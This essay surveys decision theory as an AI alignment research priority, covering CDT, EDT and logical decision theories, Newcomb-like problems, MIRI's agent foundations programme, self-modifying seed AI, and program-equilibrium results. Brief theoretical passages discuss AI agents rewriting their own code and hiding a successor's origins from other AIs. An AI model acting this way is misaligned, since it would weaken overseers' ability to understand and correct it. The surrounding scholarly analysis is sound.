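# Decision theory as a research priority in AI alignment

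## What decision theory is and how research priorities are compared

Decision theory is the study of which option an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. It goes back to Pascal and Bernoulli, and until recently nearly everyone who worked on it was a philosopher, economist or statistician. Starting around 2009, a few groups concerned with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also funded this work. The main one was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which works to prevent suffering on a very large scale, joined later. Their reasoning was roughly that AI systems much more capable than people would make very important decisions, while nobody could yet state exactly what a good decision is. Critics, many of whom expected advanced AI to come from machine learning, replied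 that the work was irrelevant to such systems or premature.

The dispute is over whether decision theory deserves money and people that could go to other work on AI safety. This is separate from the question of which decision theory is correct. Someone can hold a firm opinion on that question and still think the subject is a poor use of a safety budget.

### Agents and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines an agent as an entity, usually a person, that can deliberate and act. AI researchers also use the word for programs that select actions. Orthodox decision theory represents an agent's beliefs as probabilities and its preferences as utilities, which are numbers that measure how much the agent wants each outcome.

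An agent's utilities are worked out from its choices between gambles. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, and we give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If she is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 for her. Assigning utilities this way doesn't assume that the agent is selfish or that it feels anything.

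An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome if act) × U(outcome)

The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest total. People use this rule to guide their own choices, assess the choices of others, and explain or predict what people do, as Buchak (2009) notes in a review of José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality*. Someone building an artificial agent has another use for it, because they must determine how the agent will decide.

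Most of the philosophical difficulty concerns the meaning of "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he should therefore not study. He ignores that studying makes passing more likely. The probabilities of the outcomes have to depend on the act, and the main theories disagree about what kind of dependence counts.

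According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected outcome, where the agent treats each possible act as evidence and estimates how likely each outcome is given that evidence.

According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best causal consequences. When comparing acts, the agent holds fixed everything that its act cannot influence and varies only the act's effects. An act therefore gets no credit for being evidence of a good outcome that it does not help cause.

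The logical decision theories, which include timeless (TDT), updateless (UDT) and functional (FDT) decision theory, treat a choice as the output of a computation that may also be run or predicted elsewhere. The first of them came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and the programmer Wei Dai. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, yet anyone who reads 7336 on one can be fairly sure what the other shows, because both displays depend on the same sum. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and the second would still be pink if the first had been a different colour. An agent following FDT asks which output of its decision procedure would be best, and lets everything that depends on that output vary with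 it, including other people's predictions of what it will do.

In ordinary life the three approaches recommend the same act, because an act usually correlates only with what it causes. Their recommendations differ in Newcomb-like problems, where other parts of the world predict, copy or resemble the chooser's reasoning.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the original case in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing.

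| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Each dollar counts as one unit of utility here. Under EDT, the million is 99% likely to be there given that she one-boxes, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she two-boxes, the opaque box is 99% likely to be empty, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. One-boxing is worth more, so under EDT she should one-box.

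A causal decision theorist objects that the opaque box is already full or empty, so nothing she does now can change the probability p that it contains the million. One-boxing is therefore worth $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the forecast was, so she concludes that she should take both boxes. But the predictor can follow this argument too, so an agent who reasons this way nearly always finds the opaque box empty.

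An FDT agent calculates the same two figures as an EDT agent, but for a different reason. The predictor forecasts her choice using a model of her decision procedure, so when she imagines that procedure giving a different answer, she also imagines the forecast changing to match. She therefore one-boxes and usually gets the million.

With these sums, one-boxing has the higher expected value under EDT whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

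Defenders of CDT answer the complaint that their agents end up poor by saying that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can also concede that a rational person who saw the problem coming would cultivate a disposition to one-box, while insisting that two-boxing is rational once the boxes are in place. This concession is important for AI because a designer can see the problem coming. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher's referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's work, explicitly separates the question of which rule an engineer should build into an agent so that it does best over its lifetime from the question of what it is rational to do when already facing the boxes.

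FDT and EDT both one-box, so Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking lesion problem to distinguish them. In the problem's imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. A simple EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, even though abstaining does not prevent cancer. Some versions of EDT avoid this result. Yudkowsky and Soares also use Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver who can detect lies with 99% reliability will rescue a traveller dying in the desert only if the traveller will pay her $1,000 on reaching the city. Once there, the traveller gains nothing more by paying. Their verdicts on the four cases, the last of which is discussed next, are as follows.

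| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | takes both boxes | takes one box | takes one box |
| Smoking lesion | smokes | abstains | smokes |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | refuses to pay, so gets no ride | refuses to pay, so gets no ride | pays, so gets the ride |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy | defects | cooperates | cooperates |

Philosophers have contested both FDT and this way of keeping score.

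### Playing against a copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the players are identical deterministic programs, and each knows that the other is identical.

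If p is the probability that the other program cooperates, then under CDT cooperation has a value of 2p and defection has a value of 2p + 1, so each program defects and gets 1. But the two programs always make the same choice, so the only possible results are 2 each and 1 each. Agents that take this match into account, whether as evidence or as a logical fact, cooperate and get 2. David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this is a form of Newcomb's problem, with the other player's act in place of the prediction.

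The case is unrealistic for humans, because even identical twins think differently and few people can predict a stranger's choice with much accuracy. But a developer can copy a program exactly and run many instances at once. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that such copying challenges the idea of a single agent interacting with the world. A developer can also inspect the program, or predict its choice by running it on a simulated version of the decision. Simulation works even when nobody can read the program's inner workings, as is largely true of neural networks.

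The match doesn't have to be perfect, either. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an artificial agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. Suppose the programmers make whichever choice they expect the agent to make. With the payoffs above, the agent then gets an average of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if it cooperates and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 if it defects.

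All this makes Newcomb-like problems possible for AI systems in a way they seldom are for people. Arguments about funding depend on further questions: how often the problems would arise, how much would be at stake, and whether a capable system would need human theorists to get them right.

### What alignment research is for

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what is good for people, or at least what people intend. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They divide the work into making a system pursue the goals its builders give it, specifying goals worth pursuing, and getting the system to cooperate while its builders correct their mistakes. Two approaches to this work matter for the dispute over decision theory.

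Agent foundations is MIRI's theoretical programme on reasoning and choice. It aims to give precise accounts of ideas such as agency and optimisation, which *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) describes as "fairly fuzzy and undertheorized". Decision theory was one part of the programme. Other parts covered how an agent can model a world that contains the agent itself, how it should reason about logical facts it has not had time to work out, and how it can trust agents more intelligent than itself.

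Prosaic alignment research assumes that developers will build advanced AI with machine-learning methods like today's. Researchers in this area study how to train, test and oversee such systems without waiting for a general theory of rational agency.

Participants in the 2017 debate over MIRI's programme called agent foundations "highly reliable agent design" (HRAD). Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, count HRAD among the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

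### How funders compare causes

Funders in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, commonly compare problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how much better things would go if someone solved the problem. Neglectedness is how few people and how little money already go to it, and tractability is how much progress additional effort would buy. In the more formal versions the three multiply together:

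good per extra person = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more effort) × (% more effort per extra person)

The last factor accounts for neglectedness. One more researcher adds 10% to a field of ten people and 0.1% to a field of a thousand. Other things equal, the newcomer to the small field does a hundred times as much good, but this advantage disappears if the small field is also a hundred times less tractable.

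When the framework is applied to decision theory, scale means the share of the danger from AI that better decision theory could remove, which may be small. Neglectedness is ambiguous evidence, since a field may be neglected because nobody has noticed it or because capable people looked at it and chose other work. The comparison also has to account for what each researcher would otherwise have done, quite possibly other alignment work.

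MIRI chose its topics by a related test. Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda favours problems that are tractable, uncrowded, specifically useful for alignment, and unsafe to delegate to AI systems. They left out program verification, for instance, mainly because an active community was already studying it. They called a problem tractable if it was concrete and allowed immediate progress, whereas a funder also wants that progress to add up to something that lowers the risk.

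### Irrelevant, premature, intractable

Critics of decision theory as a priority have made three complaints that often run together in argument, though each calls for different evidence.

Critics who call the work irrelevant mean that even a complete and correct decision theory would do little to make advanced AI safer. One possible reason is that the cases motivating the work are rare or can be handled without a new decision theory. Schwarz writes that Newcomb's problem "practically never arises in worlds like ours". He grants that situations resembling blackmail or the copy Prisoner's Dilemma arguably come up a lot, but he would deal with them by changing what the agent wants. A CDT agent, for example, will cooperate with its copy if it cares about the copy's payoff as much as its own. Another possible reason is that if developers train AI and never write its decision procedure, a theory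 of ideal choice may give them nothing to implement. Both reasons challenge the theory of change, the chain of steps by which research is supposed to improve outcomes, so no amount of progress within decision theory would answer them.

People who call the work premature concede that it could matter one day, but they see reason to wait. They worry that researchers who start before anyone knows what advanced AI looks like will pick the wrong questions, or spend years on questions that later researchers could settle quickly by examining real systems. Soares and Fallenstein replied in 2014 that building an aligned system requires theory that building a misaligned one does not, so ordinary AI progress might produce advanced AI before anyone understands how to align it. They expected the theory to help whether such systems were ten years away or a hundred. This is a fair reply to the objection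 about timing, but it assumes that the theory is relevant.

The objection that decision theory is intractable concerns the rate of progress, and one can accept it and still believe that the questions matter. FDT, for example, requires an agent to work out what would follow if a mathematical function gave an output that it does not give. Yudkowsky and Soares had no general method for this and called the underlying difficulty perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory. MIRI eventually came to hold a version of the objection. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* quotes the institute as "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes".

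In the funders' formula, irrelevance lowers a problem's score for scale, and intractability lowers its score for tractability. The formula has no term for prematurity, because it compares problems with one another and not work done now with work done later. The expected arrival date of advanced AI affects the complaints of intractability and prematurity in opposite ways. If advanced AI is fifty years off, a slow theoretical programme has time to finish, but researchers also have time to wait for better tools. If it is five years off, waiting makes little sense, but a programme that needs twenty years will not finish in time.

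## Why the Singularity Institute took up decision theory, 2001 to 2012

MIRI was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Its early plans relied on a small team writing a "seed AI", a program of modest intelligence that would improve itself by rewriting its own source code until it far surpassed people. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) expected such a program to enhance itself until it could decide what to do next. According to the encyclopedia entry *seed ai* on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky started in 2009, the key to success is creating adequate starting conditions.

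The institute's aim was "Friendly AI", meaning AI that benefits people and does not harm them. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) assumes by default that a single seed AI becomes superintelligent and gains nearly absolute physical power over the world. Yudkowsky thought this was the most likely outcome, and also that designers should plan for it as bridge engineers plan for ten times the expected traffic. They should assume that the program might become superintelligent in weeks or hours, with no human input while it changed its own architecture. The first version therefore could not contain an unrecoverable error, and its Friendliness had to last while the program replaced nearly everything else about itself.

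### A rule that survives rewriting

A program that edits itself judges each proposed edit with its current decision rule, so that rule affects every later version of the program, including later versions of the rule. In 2001 Yudkowsky imagined an AI that always picks the first option in alphabetical order. He expected that its actions would cancel one another out and that it would tear its own mind apart if it could modify itself. But he added that such a rule would be entirely acceptable if it somehow produced Friendly behaviour and kept doing so through self-modification.

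Nine years later, Yudkowsky (2010) made this concern more precise in *Timeless Decision Theory*. He called a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent if an agent using it wishes she had a different one. Such an agent lacks reflective stability because she would replace her algorithm if she could. CDT has this defect in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a CDT agent can edit her own code and learns of the problem before the predictor examines her. Adding an exception that makes her one-box would cause the predictor to fill the opaque box, so the edit is the better act by CDT's own standard.

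This is a curiosity for a human philosopher, but the institute expected its program to have this power over its own code. LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* explains that an AI whose present and future choices conflict has an incentive to modify itself, and that self-modification is inherently risky. Edge's profile *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* lists among his main concerns a decision theory for agents that keep stable preferences while rewriting their source code.

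Yudkowsky limited the test to problems in which the payoff depends only on what an agent decides, or would decide, and not on how it reaches the decision. He did not count every wish for a different algorithm as a defect. If a superintelligence threatens to kill an agent's daughter unless the agent chooses alphabetically, any sensible agent that can rewrite itself will start choosing alphabetically. Newcomb's problem qualifies if the predictor cares only about the choice. Yudkowsky also admitted that nobody had a formal method for computing the expected utility of a whole decision algorithm, so he could demonstrate inconsistency only one problem at a time.

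### How UDT and TDT arose

Yudkowsky mentioned his timeless decision theory on LessWrong well before he published it. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) began by remarking that there seemed little hope of seeing it soon. He then offered his own theory, which became known as updateless decision theory. *Timeline of decision theory* traces Dai's ideas back to mailing-list posts from 1999 and 2006. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai recalls that anthropic reasoning, the study of what an observer should infer from the fact of its own existence, first led him in this direction, so AI was not his only motive.

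Dai nevertheless posed the question as a programmer's. An AI has source code S and an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output Y. It can't settle the matter by running S, because the question is what S should be. Dai's answer treats the world as a program, or a set of possible programs, in which S appears as a subroutine. The AI asks how those programs would run if S returned one output or another on input X, and it returns the Y that maximises

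Σ P(E if S returns Y) × U(E)

Here E is a complete history of all the programs the AI cares about, and U(E) is how much it values that history. If another program contains different code that always gives the same output as S, the AI also counts the effects of that output.

The theory is called updateless because the AI does not discard possibilities that its input has ruled out. This changes the agent's decision in counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov had posted on LessWrong five months earlier. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. According to LessWrong's entry on the problem, agents following CDT or EDT now refuse to pay, although both would have agreed to if asked before the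 toss.

Dai wrote the problem out as a short program in which the AI starts with $100. If Omega predicts perfectly, an AI that pays on heads ends with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while an AI that refuses keeps its $100 either way. Paying costs $50 on average, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of receiving $10,000 on tails by more than one percentage point. Under UDT, the AI pays without having to bind itself in advance.

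Dai left two parts of the design unspecified. He assumed that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" would estimate what follows from S returning a given output, and that somebody could translate human preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. He described both as open problems, and the first remained unsolved in FDT.

Six days after Dai's post, Yudkowsky (2009) wrote in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that an agent should choose as though it controls the output of the abstract computation it implements, everywhere that computation runs. He represented the computation's unknown answer as a node in a causal diagram and made every copy and simulation of the agent depend on that node. He claimed that this theory solved 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature, and that a CDT agent able to modify itself would turn into "a crippled and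 inelegant form of TDT". The institute published the full paper in 2010. Dai had revised UDT that February so that an agent chooses a complete policy, with an act for every possible observation, instead of one act at a time.

Neither theory settled the question of stability. One LessWrong contributor argued that a TDT agent would have reason to rewrite itself towards UDT, much as a CDT agent has reason to move towards TDT. The contributor thought that UDT was stable practically by definition and that it gave little guidance on how to choose a strategy.

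Dai produced a case in which TDT is unstable. Omega invites you to submit a program to a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament against its own TDT programs, which can read your program's code. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. Each of Omega's programs is equally likely to face another TDT program or yours. If you submit a CDT program, which will defect, Omega's programs still average 2.5 by cooperating (half of 5 plus half of 0) and only 1 by defecting, so they cooperate and your program gets 6. If you submit a TDT program, everyone cooperates and it gets 5. Even someone who follows TDT therefore does better by submitting a CDT program.

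Yudkowsky replied that the case was not among the problems for which he claimed stability, because Omega's programs responded to how their opponent decides. He also wondered whether the programs might defect against anyone who submitted a CDT program, to give people a reason to submit TDT. He listed the question of who acts first in such a contest as unsolved, and it came up again nine years later in his argument about the successors of CDT agents.

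### Why not let the AI repair its own decision theory?

An obvious objection to all this work is that people would not need to solve decision theory before building a seed AI. The institute expected such an AI to find and replace many of its own flawed parts. If the institute's researchers could discover that CDT loses money to predictors, a program on its way to superintelligence could surely discover it too and install something better.

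In 2001 Yudkowsky had some sympathy with this idea. *Creating Friendly AI* describes a perfect Friendly AI as one that would act well even if all its programmers had misunderstood what Friendliness required. If a later researcher wrote a better book with a different underlying philosophy, the AI would redesign itself to match. He presented this as an ideal, but he also thought the programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, and his practical design relied on the AI's ability to recover from them.

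By 2010 Yudkowsky had an argument against relying on self-repair. An agent evaluates repairs with the rule it already has, so a bad rule may lead the agent to keep it. He returned to the example of an agent that always chooses the alphabetically first option. When asked to choose a decision theory, it picks "alphabetical", which comes before "causal" and "evidential". This agent is perfectly stable but useless, so reflective stability alone can't show that a rule is good.

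CDT has a subtler version of the problem, which Yudkowsky called a blind spot. He imagined a Newcomb's problem in which a black hole is heading for Earth. The clear box holds a device with a 5% chance of deflecting it, and the opaque box holds either nothing or a device with a 99% chance. Before the predictor acts, a CDT agent will edit itself to take only the opaque box. If it hasn't done so by the time the predictor acts, it agrees that an earlier edit would have been better, but it thinks it is now too late and takes both boxes. A CDT agent thus edits itself only for predictions that the edit can still influence.

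Yudkowsky gave a more general reason in a 2012 LessWrong comment, saying he was sceptical of any proposal to have an AI compute the answer to a philosophical question that its makers could not solve themselves. He argued that such questions are hard because nobody knows which procedure would give the right answer, not because they are well-specified calculations too long for a human mind. Anyone who knew the right procedure could probably work out the answer with little computing power. He compared the proposal to a program that needs a thousand years of processor time to solve the problem of free will. He granted that this was possible in principle, but thought any claim to know that a given program would output the correct answer was very unreliable.

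This is a strong argument against handing the question to a program that nobody has made competent at philosophy. It is weaker against a system that could learn to do philosophy as people do, since people sometimes solve philosophical problems without already having a procedure. Dai held roughly this view. He thought an AI should be able to come up with ideas like UDT by itself, and that understanding how people arrive at them might matter more than finding a reflectively stable decision algorithm, because otherwise the AI could be stuck with its makers' mistakes. Yudkowsky replied that Dai had found UDT long before finding any algorithm for discovering decision theories because the second task is much harder. He said he had once tried to design an AI that would work out ethics while he was still confused about it himself, and it had not worked.

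### Son-of-CDT and the $10 game

Yudkowsky developed the point about blind spots in a 2018 Facebook discussion, which Dai reprinted in a LessWrong thread in 2026. Michael Cohen, who agreed with MIRI on most other matters, had said that a superintelligent CDT agent with the right goals would have an over 99% chance of securing humanity's future, and asked why anyone expected such an agent to fail. He wanted to move effort from decision theory to other foundational problems, such as how to give an AI goals that refer to things in its environment.

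Yudkowsky answered with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes a division of $10 and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose a CDT agent makes the proposal to an agent that follows a logical decision theory (LDT). The LDT agent simulates the CDT agent's reasoning to work out what the CDT agent would offer someone certain to refuse anything less than $9.99. The CDT agent would offer $9.99, because that leaves it a cent and a lower offer leaves it nothing. The LDT agent therefore adopts that policy of refusal. The policy is profitable only because the CDT agent gives in, but the CDT agent cannot take this into account, because nothing it does now can physically change what the LDT agent has already worked out about its reasoning.

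The CDT agent might try to escape by building a successor that never gives away more than half. Whether this works depends on how the LDT agent sets its policy.

| Successor | LDT policy is fixed whatever the CDT agent builds | LDT policy responds to the successor actually built |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in and offers $9.99 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Never offers more than $5 | $0 | $5 |

Yudkowsky argued that the CDT agent would expect the situation in the middle column. It would predict that the LDT agent had already foreseen any attempt to become unexploitable and would keep refusing. The CDT agent would see no link between its choice of successor and that refusal, so it would build a successor that takes the cent. This successor, which Yudkowsky called Son-of-CDT, would no longer be a plain CDT agent, but it would have the same weakness, as would anything it built.

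Cohen asked which agents the LDT agent would count as sons. If the category covers every agent created after some CDT agent existed, it covers everyone, because human causal decision theorists already exist. An LDT system whose human designer had a CDT ancestor would also have to settle for a cent. If the category is narrower, the LDT agent will treat some new agents fairly, and the CDT agent will build one of those. Yudkowsky replied that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm, as well defined as CDT itself, that CDT agents would tend to build. Cohen was unconvinced because what a CDT agent builds depends on which adversaries it expects to meet, so the successor could be almost anything.

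Cohen seems to have the stronger argument in this part of the exchange. If the LDT agent judges successors by their algorithm, the CDT agent can move to the right-hand column by building a successor with a different algorithm. To keep it in the middle column, the LDT agent must refuse $5 even from a successor that will never offer more, and so get nothing. The threat to refuse is profitable only if CDT agents expect it to hold and build successors that yield. Yudkowsky had left this question of who acts first open in 2009, and neither man offered a formal model that would settle it.

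Linda Linsefors made the related objection that the LDT agent has to know where the successor came from to exploit it. A CDT agent could build a successor that was not exploitable if it could conceal the successor's history, or just leave the LDT agent unsure of it. Her objection depends on how well an AI could hide its origins from another superintelligence, which is an empirical question.

Cohen also argued that the confrontation might never happen, because a first AI with unlimited scope would gain a decisive advantage and prevent anyone from building a rival that could challenge it. A more limited AI would also have to prevent such rivals to secure humanity's future, and once its makers knew how to achieve that, a better decision theory would add nothing. He acknowledged that relying on this argument would concede much of the original dispute. The argument also does not cover rivals built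 by distant civilisations, which an AI could not prevent, though such rivals could matter only in more speculative ways.

Yudkowsky had granted much of what Cohen wanted. He thought the first advanced AI should perform a limited task that stops someone else's unaligned AI from destroying the world a few months later. He believed CDT could plausibly be good enough for this system if it considered only things close to it in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent in every domain, and could not freely modify itself. He considered CDT unsuitable for ambitious projects that hand the future to an AI, but he advised against trying those first.

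He still wanted builders to study logical decision theories, so that they would know which restrictions a CDT system needs. He compared them to programmers choosing a sorting method. He would have more trust in a programmer who understood the more complicated quicksort but chose mergesort because it was easier to debug than in one who chose mergesort because it was the best method they could understand. This reason for the research is more modest than the earlier one based on seed AI, and it is close to what MIRI called deconfusion. People need to understand the theory well enough to avoid its problems, which may take much less work than completing it.

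### The sceptics of 2010 to 2012

In 2010 a LessWrong commenter questioned whether decision theory deserved priority over any other basic science. The commenter accepted that it could lead to a Friendly AI if people had time to complete every step before an intelligence explosion, but doubted that they did, because nobody had broken the later steps into concrete tasks. Without those steps, the commenter argued, one could tell a hopeful story about any field. For example, solid-state physics might produce cheap technology, which would calm political unrest and so make armies more careful with AI, buying time for a better approach to safety. The commenter added that if the plan ever looked tractable, academics would probably take up the decision theory themselves.

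The physics comparison is a little unfair, because a seed AI would need a decision rule and the route from solid-state physics to safe AI is much longer. But it was reasonable to ask for the intermediate steps. Dai's two blanks show how much work remained to turn an elegant formula into a program that anyone could run. The commenter also admitted to finding decision theory unattractive and perhaps underrating it for that reason.

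In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in a LessWrong post called "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" why he did not recommend donating to the institute. He doubted that an AI built to maximise a supposedly Friendly utility function would be safe, since an error in the theory behind it could be disastrous, and he thought the institute's scenario depended on many separate assumptions all being true. He also complained that the institute neglected "tool" AI. His example was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user. If advanced AI were built this way, people would still make the final choice of action, and the reflective stability of the program's decision rule would matter much less.

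## What MIRI's agent foundations programme produced, 2013 to 2018

The LessWrong commenter of 2010 had complained that nobody had broken the later steps towards a Friendly AI into concrete tasks. Soares and Fallenstein partly addressed this in MIRI's 2014 research agenda, which set out specific technical problems that they thought ordinary AI research might not solve.

Soares and Fallenstein justified the programme with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a machine's steps follow from one another by necessity and chess moves do not. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers knew from his description exactly what problem their shortcuts had to solve. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equally clear statement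 of the problem for general intelligence before anyone built it.

Decision theory was one of four topics in the part of the agenda on highly reliable agent designs. The aim was to define the best available action for an agent that is part of the world it acts on. If the agent and the world are both deterministic, the agent will take exactly one action, so a theory has to explain what would happen if the agent took any of the others.

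The topic of world models covered how an agent can model a world that contains it, and how it could find the things it values, such as diamonds, in a model built from unfamiliar physics. Another topic was logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows. For example, an engineer can know every part of a complicated machine without having worked out where a ball dropped into it will come out, but standard probability theory assumes that anyone who knows the machine knows the answer. The remaining topic, Vingean reflection, was named after the writer Vernor Vinge and concerned how an agent can trust a more intelligent successor when it can't work out in advance everything the successor will do.

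Soares and Fallenstein thought that a satisfactory theory of counterfactuals would need a theory of logical uncertainty. They also thought that existing causal methods were probably good enough to support smarter-than-human AI, so they did not claim that the research was necessary to make AI capable. But they thought that systems using those methods might systematically act badly even if their goals were good.

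### Cooperation by proof

An early result came out of a MIRI workshop in April 2013. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied a single round of the game between two programs that can read each other's source code before choosing. In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee had each described a program, which the MIRI group called CliqueBot, that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit CliqueBot, but if a programmer adds an irrelevant comment to one of two identical copies, both will defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two programs that both try this will simulate each other forever.

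The group's alternative, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, using Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it doesn't. Two FairBots always cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev had first shown in an unpublished draft. This isn't obvious, because each one's choice depends on the other's, so mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation.

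The proof for two FairBots uses Löb's theorem, which the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove, for some statement S, that "if there is a proof of S, then S is true". By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove S itself.

1. Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. Suppose there is a proof of S. Then there is also a proof that each program cooperates.
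3. Each program finds the proof that its opponent cooperates, and its code tells it to cooperate in return. S is therefore true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 follow from the source code, so the formal system can prove that a proof of S would make S true.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove S. Both programs find the proof, and both cooperate.

The two FairBots don't need to share a programming language or even a formal system. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can get FairBot to cooperate and then defect against it.

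FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. With the payoffs from the earlier example, it gets 2 points when it could have got 3 by defecting. The group therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove, in a slightly stronger formal system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

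| Opponent | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |
| Always defects | defects | defects | defects |
| Exact copy of itself | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| Itself, written differently | defects | cooperates | cooperates |

Some readers may think PrudentBot is wrong to exploit CooperateBot. The group replied with a deliberately silly example, in which someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus could mutate into a form that puts its host in hospital, with a small chance of a wider outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. This situation has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma against a CooperateBot, yet nobody thinks the person should spread the cold to reward the virus for not mutating.

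PrudentBot is not the best possible program, and the group found several obstacles to defining "best". For any two programs of this proof-based type that behave differently against some opponent of the same type, there is a third that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. The method also gives no guidance in games with several good outcomes, where the players have to bargain over which to choose. The setting is artificial, since real agents seldom have a perfectly reliable way to exchange source code and the search for a proof might take impossibly long. Barasz and colleagues described their theorems as "only a demonstration that it is possible" for a more advanced decision theory to work, and not evidence that one was practical.

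Other researchers have built on the result. Andrew Critch extended Löb's theorem to reasoners with limited resources in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), and published a paper on the subject in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines whether different designs for cooperative programs are compatible. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) rederives FairBot's cooperation from Löb's theorem.

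This theorem contributes to game theory by showing that programs with different code can cooperate safely, but it leaves part of the decision problem unsolved. FairBot never compares the outcomes of cooperating and defecting, because its programmers made that comparison when they wrote its rule. The theorem doesn't explain how an agent that weighs its own options would come to act like such a program.

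### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

The programme's most substantial theorem came from its work on logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit might sensibly give this a probability of 10%. But under the laws of probability, a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, and a true mathematical statement follows from every other statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. So if the digit is a 7, an ideal probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating the digit.

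Garrabrant and colleagues treated a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents stands for a probability of 10%. As a theorem prover slowly outputs results, simple trading programs search for prices that don't make sense. Suppose shares in a statement cost 30 cents and shares in its negation cost 40 cents. A trader can buy one of each for 70 cents and be sure of receiving $1, even without knowing what the statement means. Roughly, a reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking a limited amount.

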